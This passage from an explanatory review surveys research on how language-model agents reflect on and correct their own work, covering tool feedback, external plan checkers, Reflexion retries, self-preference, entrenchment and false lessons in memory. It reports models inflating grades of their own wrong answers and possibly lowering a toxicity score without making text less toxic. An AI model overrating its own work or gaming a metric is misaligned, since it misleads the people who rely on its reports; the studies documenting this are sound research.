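| TabMWP, mathematics with tables | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on the factual questions, but running the program added only one or two points on the mathematics problems. This is probably because a search result can contain the missing fact, while an interpreter shows only what the program did, and a program with the wrong formula often runs without errors. On another set of mathematics problems, an older model's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the interpreter.

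Gou and colleagues also gave ChatGPT feedback from a tool that scores text for toxicity. This reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 19.2% to 4.0%, whereas self-criticism without the tool raised it to 22.3%. But the same tool scored the final output, so the model may partly have learned to lower that score without making the text less toxic.

The critiques seem to have helped more than extra attempts alone. In one comparison, Gou and colleagues used an answer key both to decide which answers to factual questions needed correction and to pick the best of several fresh answers. With ChatGPT, correction scored an average of 3.3 points higher than picking the best fresh answer, though it scored about a point lower on TriviaQA.

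### When an external program has the final say

In CRITIC, the model still interprets the tool's output and decides whether its answer needs more work. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives that decision to external programs.

In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examine it. "Hard" critics check correctness. For example, the program VAL checks a plan against a formal description of the available actions and the goal. Other critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the model receives feedback and proposes another. The feedback may be just "try again", one error or a full list of errors. A plan reaches the user only if every hard critic accepts it.

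This provides a guarantee much like the one for the sorting program with a checked proof. If the formal description is accurate, any plan that VAL accepts is correct, even if the model reasoned poorly. If the description leaves out a locked door, VAL may accept a plan that fails at the door. A language model can help write the description, but Kambhampati and colleagues want a human expert to check it.

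The design doesn't guarantee that the model will find an acceptable plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success reached 82% in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in Logistics, which involves moving packages. In a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%. On the remaining problems in that version, the user would have received no plan rather than a wrong one.

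Kambhampati and colleagues are less impressed by Reflexion's results in ALFWorld, arguing that the simulator does the checking and that an agent can usually recover from a bad action. Those results are therefore weak evidence that Reflexion would succeed at tasks where one mistake, such as deleting a file, can make success impossible.

The model's own critique may be unnecessary when a reliable external check is available. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam and Marquez, 2023) found that GPT-4 planned worse when it checked its own plans than when an external program checked them, partly because GPT-4 approved many invalid plans. Replacing a simple verdict with detailed feedback made little difference. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports good results without any critique when the model makes many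 guesses and a sound verifier picks out a correct one.

### Is a lesson better than another attempt?

A fair test of reflection therefore has to compare it with the same number of fresh attempts. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with three inexpensive current models. Each agent had two versions, which shared the same first attempt at each task. After a failure, one version wrote lessons as in Reflexion before trying again, while the other started again without them. Each version had up to six attempts per task. The tasks were 640 small web-browser jobs from the MiniWoB benchmark and 100 WebShop requests.

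| Model | MiniWoB, retry only | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry only | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion scored higher in four of the six comparisons. On WebShop, where it had failed in 2023, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 16 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25). But it lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's scores on both benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a gain with one model will carry over to another.

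Bai and colleagues also ran an agent built on GPT-4o mini on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks. After six attempts, it had solved 76.1% with lessons and 74.6% without. This 1.5-point gap is far smaller than the 22 points in the 2023 experiment, though that experiment used another model and more attempts. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent's final accuracy was 49% with lessons and 50% without. Retrying alone corrected 14 answers that were wrong at first, whereas Shinn and colleagues had reported that it corrected none.

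On ALFWorld, the agents with and without lessons solved similar numbers of tasks, but not the same ones. The agent with lessons solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Lessons can help an agent avoid a known mistake, but they can also make it stick to a wrong explanation of what happened. In one WebShop case, the agent with lessons failed all six attempts, while the one without them tried a different product and succeeded on the second.

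Bai and colleagues showed the ALFWorld agent its lessons before only some attempts. The agent repeated a failed sequence of actions about 11% of the time with the lessons and 38% without them. No exact repeat succeeded, but most of the new sequences failed too. Showing the lessons before three quarters of the attempts, chosen at random, gave the highest final score, 81.3%, although its lead over showing them every time could be due to chance.

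Models can also stay too close to their earlier work when they reread it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models often reproduced nearly the same program after reading their failed one. Written reflection reduced this repetition, but not enough to beat starting afresh. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

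### Feedback that names the mistake

Reflection looks better in *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where some of the feedback stated exactly what was wrong. Twelve models wrote programs for 81 moderate-sized optimisation problems, such as cutting ordered lengths from as few pieces of stock as possible. Each program had to follow a prescribed method and could report a solution as optimal only after proving that no better one existed. Software checked the solution, and GPT-6 Astra read the code to judge whether it followed these rules.

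Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry after a written diagnosis fixed 94 of them (79%), while one fresh attempt fixed 67 (56%). Over all retries, the success rate was 66% after a diagnosis and 39% for fresh attempts, but the rate for fresh attempts includes more repeated failures on the same hard problems. After ten attempts, the gap had almost closed, with 117 fixed using diagnoses and 110 using fresh attempts.

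On one cutting problem, Claude Sonnet 5's program found an optimal solution with 87 pieces, but it had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated, which did not prove that the solution was optimal. The judge explained this, the model included the explanation in its reflection, and the next program added the missing check. The answer stayed the same, but the claim that it was optimal was now justified. Without reflection, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the mistake in all ten attempts.

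After the judge named a fault this way, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback was only that the solution wasn't good enough, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64. That fits the idea that a lesson is most useful when it passes on specific outside information. But the faults also differed in how hard they were to fix. An overstated claim can be fixed by labeling the solution "feasible" instead of "optimal", whereas finding a better solution may require a new approach.

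Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the reflecting agents also received their previous code, so the written advice may not account for all of the gain. Much of the effect also comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. It made 92 of the 96 unproven claims, and if the judge had accepted such claims, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem at the first attempt, so reflection could not improve their results.

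### Lessons for other tasks

In all these experiments, the agent retried the same task or a close variant. Other systems, such as ReasoningBank, store lessons for different tasks, where a fact like the lamp's location no longer helps. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 kinds of agent memory and found that none worked well in every setting. Memory helped most when tasks were hard or the prompt lacked necessary information. Stored procedures helped agents carry out tasks when the earlier experience matched the new task's structure, but giving a model a long record to read remained highly competitive.

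An agent's score may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks resemble the earlier ones, so the rise alone doesn't show that its lessons transfer. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) therefore measures performance on the series and on held-out tasks separately, and also checks whether new lessons make the agent worse at old tasks.

A lesson can worsen even the decision that inspired it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) returns an agent to that decision and measures how the lesson changes the probability of each possible action. Some lessons made a failed action more likely, and some made a successful action less likely. An agent's overall success rate can hide such lessons because it doesn't show each lesson's effect.

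## Which biases can reflection add or strengthen?

A lesson adds a bias if it makes a failed action more likely on every later run. Reflection can also add bias before an agent stores any lesson, when the model grades its work, explains a failure or reconsiders an answer. Researchers often borrow names for these biases from human psychology, but the names describe patterns in a model's output, such as overrating its own work, which don't require feelings like pride.

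### Self-preference

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output more highly than the quality justifies. One likely cause is that a model assigns high probability to the text it writes, and it may treat familiar wording as a sign of quality.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model then criticised and revised its translation up to ten times, and the software kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous version. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. As a check on the automatic quality measure, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before and after the revisions. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the student's:

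| Model | Overrating of the first draft | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The student found no measurable improvement in quality. GPT-4 first translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this draft −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but had not corrected the error about diabetes. GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

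Some of this growth would occur with any unreliable judge, even one with no preference for its own work. Suppose a model writes 11 equally good drafts, and its scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The draft with the highest score is the one with the most favourable error, and it will be overrated by about 6.3 points on average. This is close to the 6.5 points by which GPT-4's overrating grew. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had Llama 2 7B pick the best of several translations. It overrated a single translation by 8.75 points and the highest-scoring of 32 by 20.9.

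Selection doesn't explain why the models overrated their first drafts. They may have been lenient judges of Yoruba translation, but another experiment makes this less likely for GPT-4 and Gemini, because both underrated translations by a different system. When they rewrote those translations in their own words, the quality fell, but they treated the new versions as improvements.

Self-preference is not inevitable. The gap levelled off after five rounds for Llama 2 70B, though it kept growing for the two smaller versions. Translations also improved steadily when the models received feedback from a separate scoring program on where their errors were and how serious they were. However, that program had access to a correct translation, which an agent usually doesn't have. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date.

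The revisions became more fluent and easier to understand, so a developer who reads a few of them could overrate them, as the model did.

### Entrenchment

When an agent reflects, its input includes its earlier reasoning, and a language model is often more likely to continue an argument than to overturn it. In later rounds, the agent may therefore defend its first answer instead of testing it.

*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Reflexion experiments and found that, on difficult examples, the reflections often restated the faulty reasoning, justified it with further faulty reasoning or made superficial edits. Some programs contained the same off-by-one error in attempt after attempt. Reflexion still raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on 100 hard HotpotQA questions from 32% to 44%, and GPT-4's on HumanEval from 81.7% to 89.4%.

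A model that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake from a fresh start, so repeated mistakes don't prove that an agent is favoring its first answer. The comparison by Bai and colleagues is evidence against this bias in actions, since their agent repeated failed sequences less often when it could read its lessons. But a lesson can stop an agent from repeating an action without correcting the misunderstanding that led to it.

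Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, measured entrenchment in debates between copies of the same model. The copies discussed moves in Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take objects from a pile and can take at most twice as many as their opponent just took. Software can calculate the best move, so the experimenters knew when the models were wrong. They sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model chose each move, then held three rounds of debate. Every move that more than half of the initial responses chose gained support during the debate, whether it was right or wrong.

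They describe the process with a simple model. Let p₀ be a move's share before the debate and pₜ its share after round t. Then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀

The first term is the chance that two debaters both favour the move. The second is the chance that they disagree, multiplied by the chance that the move wins the argument. The model sets the chance of winning equal to the move's initial popularity. The formula doesn't include the quality of the argument, yet its predictions were close to the measured shares, with an average error of −2.5%.

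Subtracting pₜ from both sides gives the change per round, pₜ(1 − pₜ)(2p₀ − 1), which is positive if p₀ is above one half and negative if it is below. If a wrong move starts with 60% of the responses, its share rises to about 74% after three rounds, and the right move's share falls from 40% to about 26%.

The same arithmetic can also help the agent. If the right move starts at 60%, it too rises to 74%, just as a majority vote improves accuracy when most voters are right. So entrenchment does harm on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, which are the ones that need correction. The experiment used several copies of a model debating each other, and a single agent rereading its own notes may behave differently.

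### Favouring the chosen option

People tend to remember the options they chose as better than they were, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. An agent that compares suppliers and later writes notes on its decision could show a similar bias. If two suppliers both have small teams, it might write that this means personal attention from the one it chose and limited capacity at the one it rejected.

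Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested for choice-supportive bias in memory and evaluation in their 2025 conference paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. In the memory test, 17 models chose between pairs of options with ten features each, then had to say which features belonged to which option. Most models attributed good features more accurately to the options they had chosen. The GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, so they seem to have favoured it as an answer whether the feature was good or bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

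All the features were still in the prompt, so a model that reads its context more carefully would do better on this test even if it still favoured its choices. The evaluation test avoids this problem. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. Another agent then explained what each candidate's neutral traits implied about that candidate, and GPT-4o scored the explanations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most of the 19 models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all 19 described the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

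The prompt told the second agent which candidate "was chosen". When Zhuang and colleagues changed this to "was chosen by you", the average score rose from 2.3 to 3.5 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one. They conclude that the bias grows when a model appears to control the decision. However, the standard errors they report are so large that both changes could be due to chance.

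The agents may also have read the request as asking them to justify the decision, which is a normal response to a decision already made. That would make the bias easier to avoid, because a developer could leave the decision out of the prompt when asking for an evaluation. Larger models generally showed less bias in the memory test. In the evaluation test, many models showed less bias than 284 university-educated people, whose evaluations averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected.

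### Who gets the blame?

People tend to blame the situation for their own failures, while observers tend to blame the person. Psychologists call this actor–observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in language-model agents and suggests that they inherit it from human writing. An agent reflecting on its own failed run would then be more likely to blame a slow website and learn to wait longer, while an agent reviewing the same run would be more likely to blame a poor plan and learn to plan differently.

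Researchers can easily see this bias where there is none, because actors and observers usually have different information. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents are worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to someone else's. The agents passed work along a chain, and the experimenters planted a defect at one link. When the chain was divided among six companies, GPT agents identified the source 6.1% of the time when it was their own company and 37.2% when it was another. For Claude agents, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%.

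According to the paper, the agent at the faulty link wrongly blamed an earlier one because it saw the defect in the material it received, not because it refused to accept blame. Even when one company owned the whole chain, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the defect entered. For defects at the same position, accuracy was much the same with one company as with three. Asking the agents to be less defensive therefore wouldn't have helped.

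Agents can also be less self-serving than people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of players made risky decisions that could end in a harvest or a capture, then each player rated their own responsibility for the result. Human players took more responsibility for harvests than for captures. Llama 3.3 70B agents with assigned personas showed a significantly smaller gap. This result comes from one model in one game, but together with the company experiment it is a good reason not to assume that agents generally excuse themselves.

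### Abandoning right answers

A model that defended every answer would at least keep its right ones. Many models do the opposite when a prompt asks them to reconsider. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models 3,270 yes/no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The last column of the table follows from the other three:

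| Model | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

When a question has only two possible answers, switching away from a wrong answer always corrects it. Llama 3.1 8B switched on 68% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones, so it was only slightly more likely to switch when it was wrong. GPT-4o and o1-preview distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, but they started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that their accuracy still fell. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed more than 80% of its answers more than six times each.

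The follow-up prompt seems to act as a hint that the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer at each layer, and found nearly the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." This is understandable, because people seldom ask "Are you sure?" unless they have doubts. But when an agent's software asks it after every answer, the question is not evidence of a mistake.

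Reflection could do more harm in longer tasks. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of tasks at first and 14.2% after reviewing its own runs without being told whether they had succeeded. In one task, a model had put two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. After reflection, it tried to save effort by picking up both at once, which the simulation doesn't allow, and failed. Other runs failed because the model kept planning instead of acting. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 15.4 planning steps in failed runs and 5.3 in successful ones.

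*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) attributes such losses to the prompts, arguing that an instruction to "find problems" pushes a model to change its answer. With neutral wording and a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, every model it tested became more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also used a temperature of zero and a prompt they considered fair, yet accuracy fell. The two results are compatible if wording that looks neutral to a developer can still push a model to change its answer.

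Zhang and colleagues also reduced the wavering in two ways. Repeating the original question at the end of the prompt lowered the share of right answers that GPT-4o abandoned from 11.3% to 6.0%. Training on four to ten examples in which the model kept a right answer lowered that share to zero for all three models they trained.

That training also made review much less useful for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three models. Afterwards, review raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points, and it corrected about 2% of its wrong answers instead of 68%. It had mostly learned to keep its first answer. GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers, so for that model the training removed the harm and kept most of the benefit.

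### How can one model be both stubborn and easily swayed?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same models. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it invented advice from another language model, along with that adviser's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The experimenters either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

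Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or gave no information, the model never changed it. Some of the changes with the answer hidden were random, because the model sampled its reply again. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even though an earlier answer is not new evidence about where a city is.

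The models also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. If the model gave the advice as much weight as two independent advisers who both disagreed, its confidence would fall to 42% and it would switch. Now suppose that its earlier answer is visible, and that the model treats this as a further adviser who agrees. Its confidence goes back to 63% and it keeps the answer. The weights are invented, but they show how a model can be stubborn or easily swayed depending on what is in its prompt, with no change in what it knows about the city.

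Reflection prompts often combine two opposing influences. Seeing its earlier answer in the log tends to bias the agent towards keeping it, while an instruction such as "explain what went wrong" implies that the answer was bad. If a test has failed, the instruction is based on evidence and the agent should take it seriously. But if the software gives the same instruction after every run, the agent's decision to keep or change its answer may depend more on the wording than on the quality of its work.

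The two errors also don't cancel out, even if the model's average rate of changing answers looks reasonable. A model could keep its wrong answers on questions where it is confidently mistaken and drop its right ones where it is unsure.

### Social bias

Social bias concerns how a model treats groups of people rather than how it treats its own work. For example, a model might read a sentence about a surgeon and a nurse and assume that "he" is the surgeon. Written reasoning could help the model notice that the sentence doesn't specify who "he" is, but it could also lead the model to justify the stereotype.

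Older evidence for the harmful effect comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that telling GPT-3 models to think step by step made them more likely to give stereotyped answers. Turpin and colleagues, who introduced the hint test, also found that models sometimes wrote explanations that supported a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype. These experiments are too old to show how often current reasoning models do this, but they show that more reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce prejudice.

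An instruction to avoid stereotypes can reinforce them, but one study found that such instructions helped. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a small model, Zephyr-7B, to make its answers unbiased or its text less toxic. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, answers improved after the first instruction and did not change in later rounds. Toxicity in free text fell over several rounds and then levelled off, on average within six. An earlier version, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, appeared in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

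Liu and colleagues observed that performance under self-correction stopped changing on the tasks they tried. They say self-correction offers "convergence guarantees", but this observation is not a proof or a bound, and an answer can stop changing while it is still biased.

They also tested the effect of bad instructions by training a simple classifier to recognise toxicity in the model's activations, then inserting immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the activations immediately became much more toxic, even though the preceding instruction had been good. The model was following its latest instruction and had not acquired a lasting disposition to be fair. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and called the effect superficial, because the model corrected its answers without a corresponding internal change.

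Even a superficial improvement helps the person who receives the answer. But the developer had told the model that stereotypes were the problem, and the model only had to comply. An agent that reflects on a rejected loan application with the prompt "What could I do better?" has no such direction, and could just as easily write a lesson that treats a neighbourhood as a sign of risk.

The instruction can also make a model overcorrect. If a loan application contains clear evidence that a particular person can't repay, a model that ignores it to avoid a stereotype also departs from the evidence. A fair test has to include cases where the evidence supports the answer that matches the stereotype and cases where it supports no answer.

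### Do separate critics help?

The obvious remedy for an agent that favours its own work is to have another agent review it. Ozer and colleagues do this in Multi-Agent Reflexion. After a failed attempt, several critics with different personas, such as a sceptic or a quality-assurance engineer, each diagnose the failure. They debate for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into one reflection for the next attempt.

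With GPT-3.5, Multi-Agent Reflexion raised accuracy from Reflexion's 44% to 47% on HotpotQA, and from 76.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval. The HotpotQA gain is three questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. The HumanEval gain is larger, but Multi-Agent Reflexion allowed three attempts at each program, while the replication of Reflexion allowed two. The method also made many more model calls for each reflection, so extra computation may account for part of the difference.

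In Ozer and colleagues' system, the actor, the critics and the judge were all GPT-3.5. A persona changes what a critic looks for, so a critic told to check loop boundaries may well find an off-by-one error that a general review misses. But a persona can't supply a fact the model never learned, and Ozer and colleagues note that models often reason in the same way whatever persona they have.

Oh and colleagues also tried to make copies of one model disagree more usefully. Their method first has the model restate the game and work out a general strategy, then gives each debater a different prompt written by the model itself. Its win rate was 19 percentage points higher than that of ordinary debate. Even without a debate, the preparation raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy across four games from 40% to 57%, though it didn't help the small model Qwen3-4B. So some of the benefit came from a better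 first answer rather than better criticism.

Using a different model as the critic should help more, because *Verification Mirage* found that models are lenient towards their own mistakes. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may all share misconceptions that are common on the internet.

Some biases have simpler remedies than using a second model, such as removing "by you" from the evaluation prompt. Hiding the earlier answer reduces a model's bias towards it, but Gemma's results suggest that this also makes the model more likely to change its answer at random, so the developer has to check that the changes are improvements.

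When an agent has no external feedback, a developer can at least test how much a critic shares the agent's errors. The developer can give the critic equally convincing wrong answers from the agent and from other models, with the models' names removed, and compare how many of each it accepts.

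## How can a false lesson survive the evidence against it?

A false lesson can survive because it affects which actions the agent tries, so the agent may never see the evidence that would correct it. Du considers this self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a tool always returns errors with a certain setting, so it avoids that call and never finds out that the call works.

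### How the cycle works

Suppose an agent handles refunds and looks up orders with a tool that expects dates written as 2026-03-04. The agent writes 04/03/2026 and gets an error. In its reflection, it blames the tool rather than its date format and stores the lesson "The order lookup always fails, so search the emails instead."

On most later runs, the agent searches the emails. If it finds the order there, the lesson seems justified. If it doesn't, the agent may conclude that the company's records are unreliable, which also seems to fit the lesson. Neither result is evidence about the lookup tool, because the agent didn't call it. Occasionally it does call the tool, but it may write the date the same way and take the second error as confirmation. Both errors have the same cause, so the second is not further evidence against the tool.

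The lesson can also delay its own correction for a long time. If each call has a 25% chance of using the right date format, an agent that calls the tool on every run will need four runs on average to succeed. If the lesson cuts calls to 2% of runs, the agent will need 200. Du notes that the damage grows with the agent's lifetime, since a single false lesson in a long-running agent could affect thousands of decisions.

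### Repeated lessons in old logs

*Honest Lying* looks for false lessons in published logs of Reflexion agents. The main logs cover GPT-3.5 on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation, with up to 15 attempts per task. The agent wrote at least one lesson on 50 of these tasks.

The paper calls the memory for a task "frozen" if at least half of the lessons after the first are at least 85% similar in wording to an earlier one. This was true of 16 of the 50 tasks. None of the 121 lessons the agent wrote on those tasks named the object it was supposed to find or move. In one task, it had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt.

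The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts on the frozen tasks and 1.5 on the others. Repetition and the number of attempts had a rank correlation of 0.81, but this is partly due to how repetition is defined. The agent wrote one lesson per failed attempt, so it averaged only about 1.5 lessons on the other tasks, and a task with one lesson can't show any repetition. More failed attempts give the agent more chances to repeat itself, whatever caused the failures.

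The paper's test for a false lesson is also narrow, because it checks only whether the lesson names the target object. If the target were a mug, the test would reject "The lamp is on desk 1" even if that were true and useful, and it would accept a lesson that named the mug but completely misdiagnosed the failure.

The agent may have copied the tomato from its prompt rather than misdiagnosed its failure. Prompts for agents like this usually contain worked examples of other tasks, and a weak model can copy objects from them. The paper doesn't check whether the wrong objects appeared in such examples. If they did, changing the examples might have prevented many of these lessons. The agent would still have stored the copied material and read it before the next attempt, but the logs would be much weaker evidence that agents misunderstand their own failures.

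### Did the false lessons cause the failures?

A hard task could cause both repeated lessons and repeated failures. To test whether the lessons themselves caused the failures, the paper reran the 16 frozen tasks with GPT-3.5 and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. With up to ten attempts per task, the agent solved only two tasks, each on the first attempt. With its lessons, it had needed seven and eight attempts. The paper concludes that the lessons had harmed performance on these two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for the model with or without memory.

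Neither conclusion is secure. An agent has no lessons to read on its first attempt, so if "one trial" means the first attempt, erasing the memory can't explain the success. The success could instead be due to luck or to a change in the model since the original logs were recorded.

The conclusion about the other 14 tasks depends on inconsistent figures. The paper's table lists how many attempts the original agent took to solve each of the 16 tasks, but its bottom row gives the number solved as zero. If the individual entries are correct, the original agent solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts, despite its false lessons.

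The paper also tested two remedies. The first required the model to quote the step that failed, state the cause and write a new plan. The second used a program to list failed or repeated actions for the model to explain.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 16 | Lessons naming the right object | Average repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original logs | Inconsistent figures | 0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, memory erased | 2 | – | – |
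| GPT-3.5, model quotes the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5, program lists the failures | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

The new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, so the rise from 0% to 86% mostly shows that the model followed this instruction, not that its diagnoses were right.

The program did seem to help on one task, in which the agent had to examine a mug under a lamp. The agent had kept following a search plan suited to a different room. After the program flagged an action that had no effect, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded.

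The second remedy helped less with programming. On four HumanEval problems, a program gave the model the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four, the same number as before. Average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems before writing any lessons, which the paper counted as zero repetition. On the other two problems, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

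GPT-4o mini's results show that an agent can remember its task correctly and still fail. In one case, its lessons were numbered plans, and on nine consecutive attempts it submitted pieces of them as actions, which the simulation couldn't carry out.

### How closely do agents follow their memory?

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored past tasks and their outputs. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which Xiong and colleagues call "experience-following". This helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise it spreads the error to new tasks.

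The agents' success rates depended heavily on which runs they added to memory:

| Runs added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to memory was worse than adding none. To check whether errors in the memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same records with the correct outputs filled in, and it did better at once. When the agent added all its runs, or those a language model approved, the gap between its performance with the original records and with the corrected ones widened over time.

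These records contained past work rather than lessons, and agents may treat the two differently. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of agents built on 13 models in nine environments and observed how their behaviour changed. The agents consistently depended on raw records but often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other guidance. An agent may therefore escape the effects of a false lesson by ignoring it, but it may ignore true lessons too.

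Raw records can also bring back a lesson that a developer has deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". A false lesson affects a run, the agent stores the run, and a model later draws the same lesson from the record. If a developer deleted the refund agent's lesson, the agent's logs would still contain many runs that skipped the lookup and searched the emails. A model asked to summarise good practice from those logs could easily recommend skipping the lookup again. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

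They also tested an agent that writes fresh guidance for each task from its raw records and discards it afterwards. It did better than a version that kept the guidance:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

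The kept guidance may have been false, or it may only have been unsuited to later tasks. These results also don't show that agents do better without lessons. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark in the same study, Reflexion averaged 52.9%, while an agent with no memory of earlier runs averaged 40.6%.

### When an agent grades its own work

Xiong and colleagues got their best results by checking runs against known answers, but an agent in use often has only its own judgement. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4 mini 54%. Asadolahi and colleagues treat the stored grade as a reward because it affects how much the agent later trusts the record, so an inflated grade makes a mistake look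 like a success worth copying.

They model how such mistakes could accumulate. Let p be the share of approved records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much wrong records raise it. If the grader approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s, the share of newly approved records that are wrong is

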